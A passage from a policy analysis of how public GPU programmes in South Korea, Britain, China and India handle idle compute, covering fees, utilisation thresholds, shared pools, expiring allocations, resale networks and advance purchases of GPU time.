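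South Korea's other rules also affect whether teams return GPUs. Universities and research institutes pay nothing. Companies pay 800,000 won a month for each B200, or half that if their chief executive is 39 or younger. The full fee is less than a quarter of the roughly 3.6 million won that a GPU costs the state each month at the 2026 purchase price. Companies pay in advance. If one leaves early for unavoidable reasons, a committee decides whether to give a refund, and the company must still submit a report of the same standard as if it had finished. A company with idle GPUs therefore has little to gain by returning them before it is asked to.

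The guide also prohibits projects from sharing their GPUs with another organisation unless the project plan provides for it. This prevents companies from reselling subsidised GPU time, but a GPU idle for three weeks between experiments usually stays idle as a result. Automatic refunds for returned GPUs, with priority when the team needs them again, would give teams a reason to release them without risking the rest of their project.

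### Reviews, shared pools and several measures

A review before withdrawal is the main protection for teams with uneven workloads. A team that trains in bursts could show its schedule and the results of its last run. But a review works only if officials decide quickly and can check the team's explanation against evidence such as job records and the original plan. NIPA would also learn more by anonymously publishing the reasons teams give for low use. Stricter selection would help if most teams were waiting for data, while technical support would help with engineering problems.

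Screening applicants can reduce the number of reviews. In the April guide, capability, readiness and feasibility together counted for 30 points out of 100, and an application needed 70 to qualify. An applicant with 36 out of 40 for impact and 27 out of 30 for its contribution to the AI ecosystem could therefore qualify with only 7 of those 30 points. Setting a separate minimum for them would prevent this, but it would also favour organisations that already have engineers and data, which conflicts somewhat with the aim of widening access.

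Shared pools avoid much of the problem because no project holds particular GPUs while it isn't running anything. At the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit laboratory, about 150 researchers share thousands of GPUs, and demand is two to three times the supply. PyTorchKR's *Ai2의 GPU 인프라 개선 사례* (2026) describes how Ai2 replaced a system of job priorities with a budget of GPU-hours for each team. A job keeps its GPUs for an agreed minimum time, after which the scheduler can give them to another job.

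In a 30-day trial of the new rules, teams received 98 per cent of the GPU time they had been promised, and the worst-served of 15 allocations received 90 per cent. The slowest tenth of debugging jobs waited at least two hours before the change and at least 30 seconds after it. Occupancy was 98 per cent both before and after, so an assessment of the operator based only on occupancy would have missed the improvement in access.

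The change also made interactive sessions less convenient, because their protected time fell to at most eight hours. Some large jobs now wait longer, and Ai2 is still investigating why. The before-and-after figures are useful, but they come from one organisation that owns its cluster and employs its users. A public pool would have to share GPUs among competing companies, which need stronger separation of their data. South Korea's GPUs are also spread over several cloud companies, so a single pool would be harder to build there.

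Software can release idle GPUs much sooner than a committee can. *Stop wasting GPU allocation in Kubernetes with GPU-pruner* (Uddin, 2026) describes an open-source tool that scales down programs whose GPUs are idle. The article appeared on the developer site of Red Hat, which sells software for managing Kubernetes clusters. For a public programme, the tool's main attraction is that a team could lose an idle GPU for a few days but keep its place in the programme. Users would need a warning first, since stopping a program at the wrong moment can destroy unsaved work.

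Combining several measures makes each one harder to exploit. A funder could start a review only if average activity over three months was low and the GPUs had been idle for several weeks. That would spare an efficient team that runs something every month. In the review, the funder could ask what the project had produced. South Korea already collects some of this information in a report halfway through each allocation, a scored final evaluation and yearly surveys for five years afterwards. A slow program might pass the activity test, but experts would be more likely to notice it when they compared its GPU-hours with its results.

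### No results from the new threshold yet

There is no before-and-after evidence for the South Korean rule. NIPA announced the rule only in late November 2026. Regular service on the new B300 GPUs starts in January 2027, so their first two-month period can't end before the end of February.

Even then, the national average may be misleading. The state will add 6,376 GPUs to the 10,456 it bought in 2025. If the older ones stay at about 52 per cent and the new ones begin at 26.8 per cent, as the first purchase did in March, the average will fall to about 42 per cent without any project using its GPUs less. The ministry could avoid this by publishing a separate rate for each purchase. It could also apply the threshold first to a randomly chosen half of the projects and compare the two groups' results after six months. A rise in device activity alone wouldn't show that the threshold had worked,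 because slower code could also cause it.

### Allocations that expire

A time limit on an allocation frees capacity without anyone having to judge how well a team used it. Britain's allocations of up to 10,000 GPU-hours for first-time users expire after three months. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* page lists a Gateway route for researchers in universities, industry and other organisations, and a Rapid Access route for small and medium-sized companies.

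On a shared machine, other users' jobs can run on GPUs that a project isn't using, so its unused hours needn't be wasted. The time limit mainly stops claims to unused hours from accumulating. If 100 projects each left half of a 10,000-hour allocation unused and could keep it indefinitely, they could all claim their remaining hours in the same month, a total of 500,000 GPU-hours.

Deadlines can also cause a rush. A team that leaves all 10,000 GPU-hours to the last two weeks of a three-month period needs about 30 GPUs, instead of the four or five it would need if it spread the work evenly. If 50 teams with the same deadline did this, they would need about 1,500 GPUs, more than a quarter of Isambard-AI. Staggered end dates avoid most of this rush, and an operator can grant a short extension when a queue or an outage caused the delay.

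In South Korea, projects hold their GPUs exclusively, so an allocation runs down from its first day whether or not the project uses it. In the autumn trial of B300s, a project with one server has 43 days, or 8,256 GPU-hours. A team that needs a week to move its data and install its software loses 16 per cent of that before it starts. Short allocations therefore work best for teams that have prepared in advance. A new user may look unproductive only because set-up took most of the time.

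EuroHPC JU's hosts report to the EU only once a year, which is too late to recover hours from a project that lasts a few months, so a host would have to use its own records. Neither the British nor the European programme seems to have published figures comparing use before and after a change in its time limits.

### China's screening and resale network

China has tried to prevent idle centres by restricting which ones get built. The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), issued by the industry ministry (MIIT) and five other bodies, calls for closer scrutiny of new projects in areas where the overall 上架率 is below 50 per cent. The English translation calls this the "availability rate", but it measures the share of rack space that contains equipment. A region could therefore meet the threshold even if its servers were idle, and a well-planned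 centre could face extra scrutiny because racks elsewhere in the area are mostly empty.

The same plan sets yearly targets up to 2025 for total computing power, the number of AI centres, networks and storage, but none for utilisation. Local officials who worked towards those targets had more reason to build than to find customers. China's earlier data centre plan, for 2021 to 2023, included a 60 per cent goal. Press accounts of that goal conflict, and the later plan doesn't clarify what it was meant to measure, so it isn't safe to quote as a target for GPU use.

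In 2025 China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, reviewed the sector nationwide, tightened checks on projects planned after 20 March, and banned local governments from taking part in small computing projects. w.media's *China to build national cloud service to sell excess computing power* (2025), which relays Reuters, reports that the agency wanted to filter out projects by setting conditions such as a purchase agreement for the computing power and a minimum rate of use. An unnamed person described these conditions but did not give the thresholds.

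A purchase agreement is better evidence of demand than a forecast, because the buyer has committed money. The evidence is weaker if the buyer is another public body. According to a project manager quoted by w.media, investors and local governments had built centres expecting state bodies to become customers. If a city-owned company signs the agreement, the city still bears the loss when nobody uses the machines. A minimum rate of use is harder to check in advance, because it can only be promised until the centre exists.

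There is no good before-and-after evidence of the screening's effect. The 100 or more cancellations that Reuters counted cover 18 months, most of which came before the stricter checks began. State investment in the first part of 2025 reached 12.4 billion yuan, half the total for 2024, so spending had not obviously slowed by the summer, though some of that money probably went to projects approved earlier.

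The industry ministry and the three state telecom companies have been planning a network to sell existing centres' spare capacity across the country. Chen Yili, an engineer at a research institute under the ministry, presented a target of connecting public computing power to common standards by 2028. Chen said that users would only have to specify how much computing and network capacity they needed, not which chips. Tom's Hardware was more doubtful and suggested that the ministry might have to let customers choose the hardware. In that case, centres with Nvidia GPUs could fill up while those with Huawei chips stayed underused.

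A resale network can help a centre that customers couldn't find or book, but it can do little for one with unsuitable chips or a connection that is too slow. There seem to be no published figures for how many otherwise idle hours the network has sold.

### India pays for idle time

India's government has responded to low uptake by taking on more of the cost. It plans to buy five years of time on the 10,000 GPUs in the latest round, rather than subsidise only the hours that approved users consume. Officials told Business Standard that guaranteed sales would help suppliers attract investors.

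The table estimates what the state would pay for 10,000 GPUs in one year. It assumes that suppliers charge 115 rupees an hour, the average from earlier rounds, and that users pay 65 rupees of this under both arrangements.

| Share of hours used | State's cost if it pays for used hours | State's cost if it buys all hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10.1 billion rupees |
| 20% | 0.9 billion | 8.9 billion |
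| 50% | 2.2 billion | 7.2 billion |
| 100% | 4.4 billion | 4.4 billion |

At full use the arrangements cost the same. At 20 per cent use, buying in advance costs the state about ten times as much, and the suppliers receive five times as much as before. The state has some reason to accept this, because suppliers that expect losses may not install the GPUs. It could also negotiate a lower price in return for the guarantee. However, a fixed price for five years would be expensive if rents fell by 18 per cent a year, as they did for A100s, because an hour in the fifth year would be worth only 45 per cent of one in the first.

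The new arrangement also gives suppliers less reason to attract public users. A supplier paid by the hour gains from every additional job, but one that has already sold its hours earns the same whether the GPUs are busy or idle, and saves electricity if they are idle. The government could withhold part of the payment until users have used the hours.

Foreign sales move some of the risk of low demand in India to customers elsewhere. Officials expect suppliers to charge foreign customers commercial rates, above the subsidised price, and described the sales as a way to keep suppliers profitable until Indian demand grows. They did not say whether a supplier may resell hours that the state has bought but not allocated. A supplier that resold those hours and kept the income would be paid twice for them. The contract could require suppliers to return that income to the programme, as long as the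 meters separate public users from commercial ones.

No results are available yet. To judge whether the purchase was worthwhile, the government would need to record how many of the hours it bought reached approved users and how many hours it could have bought later at the market price.
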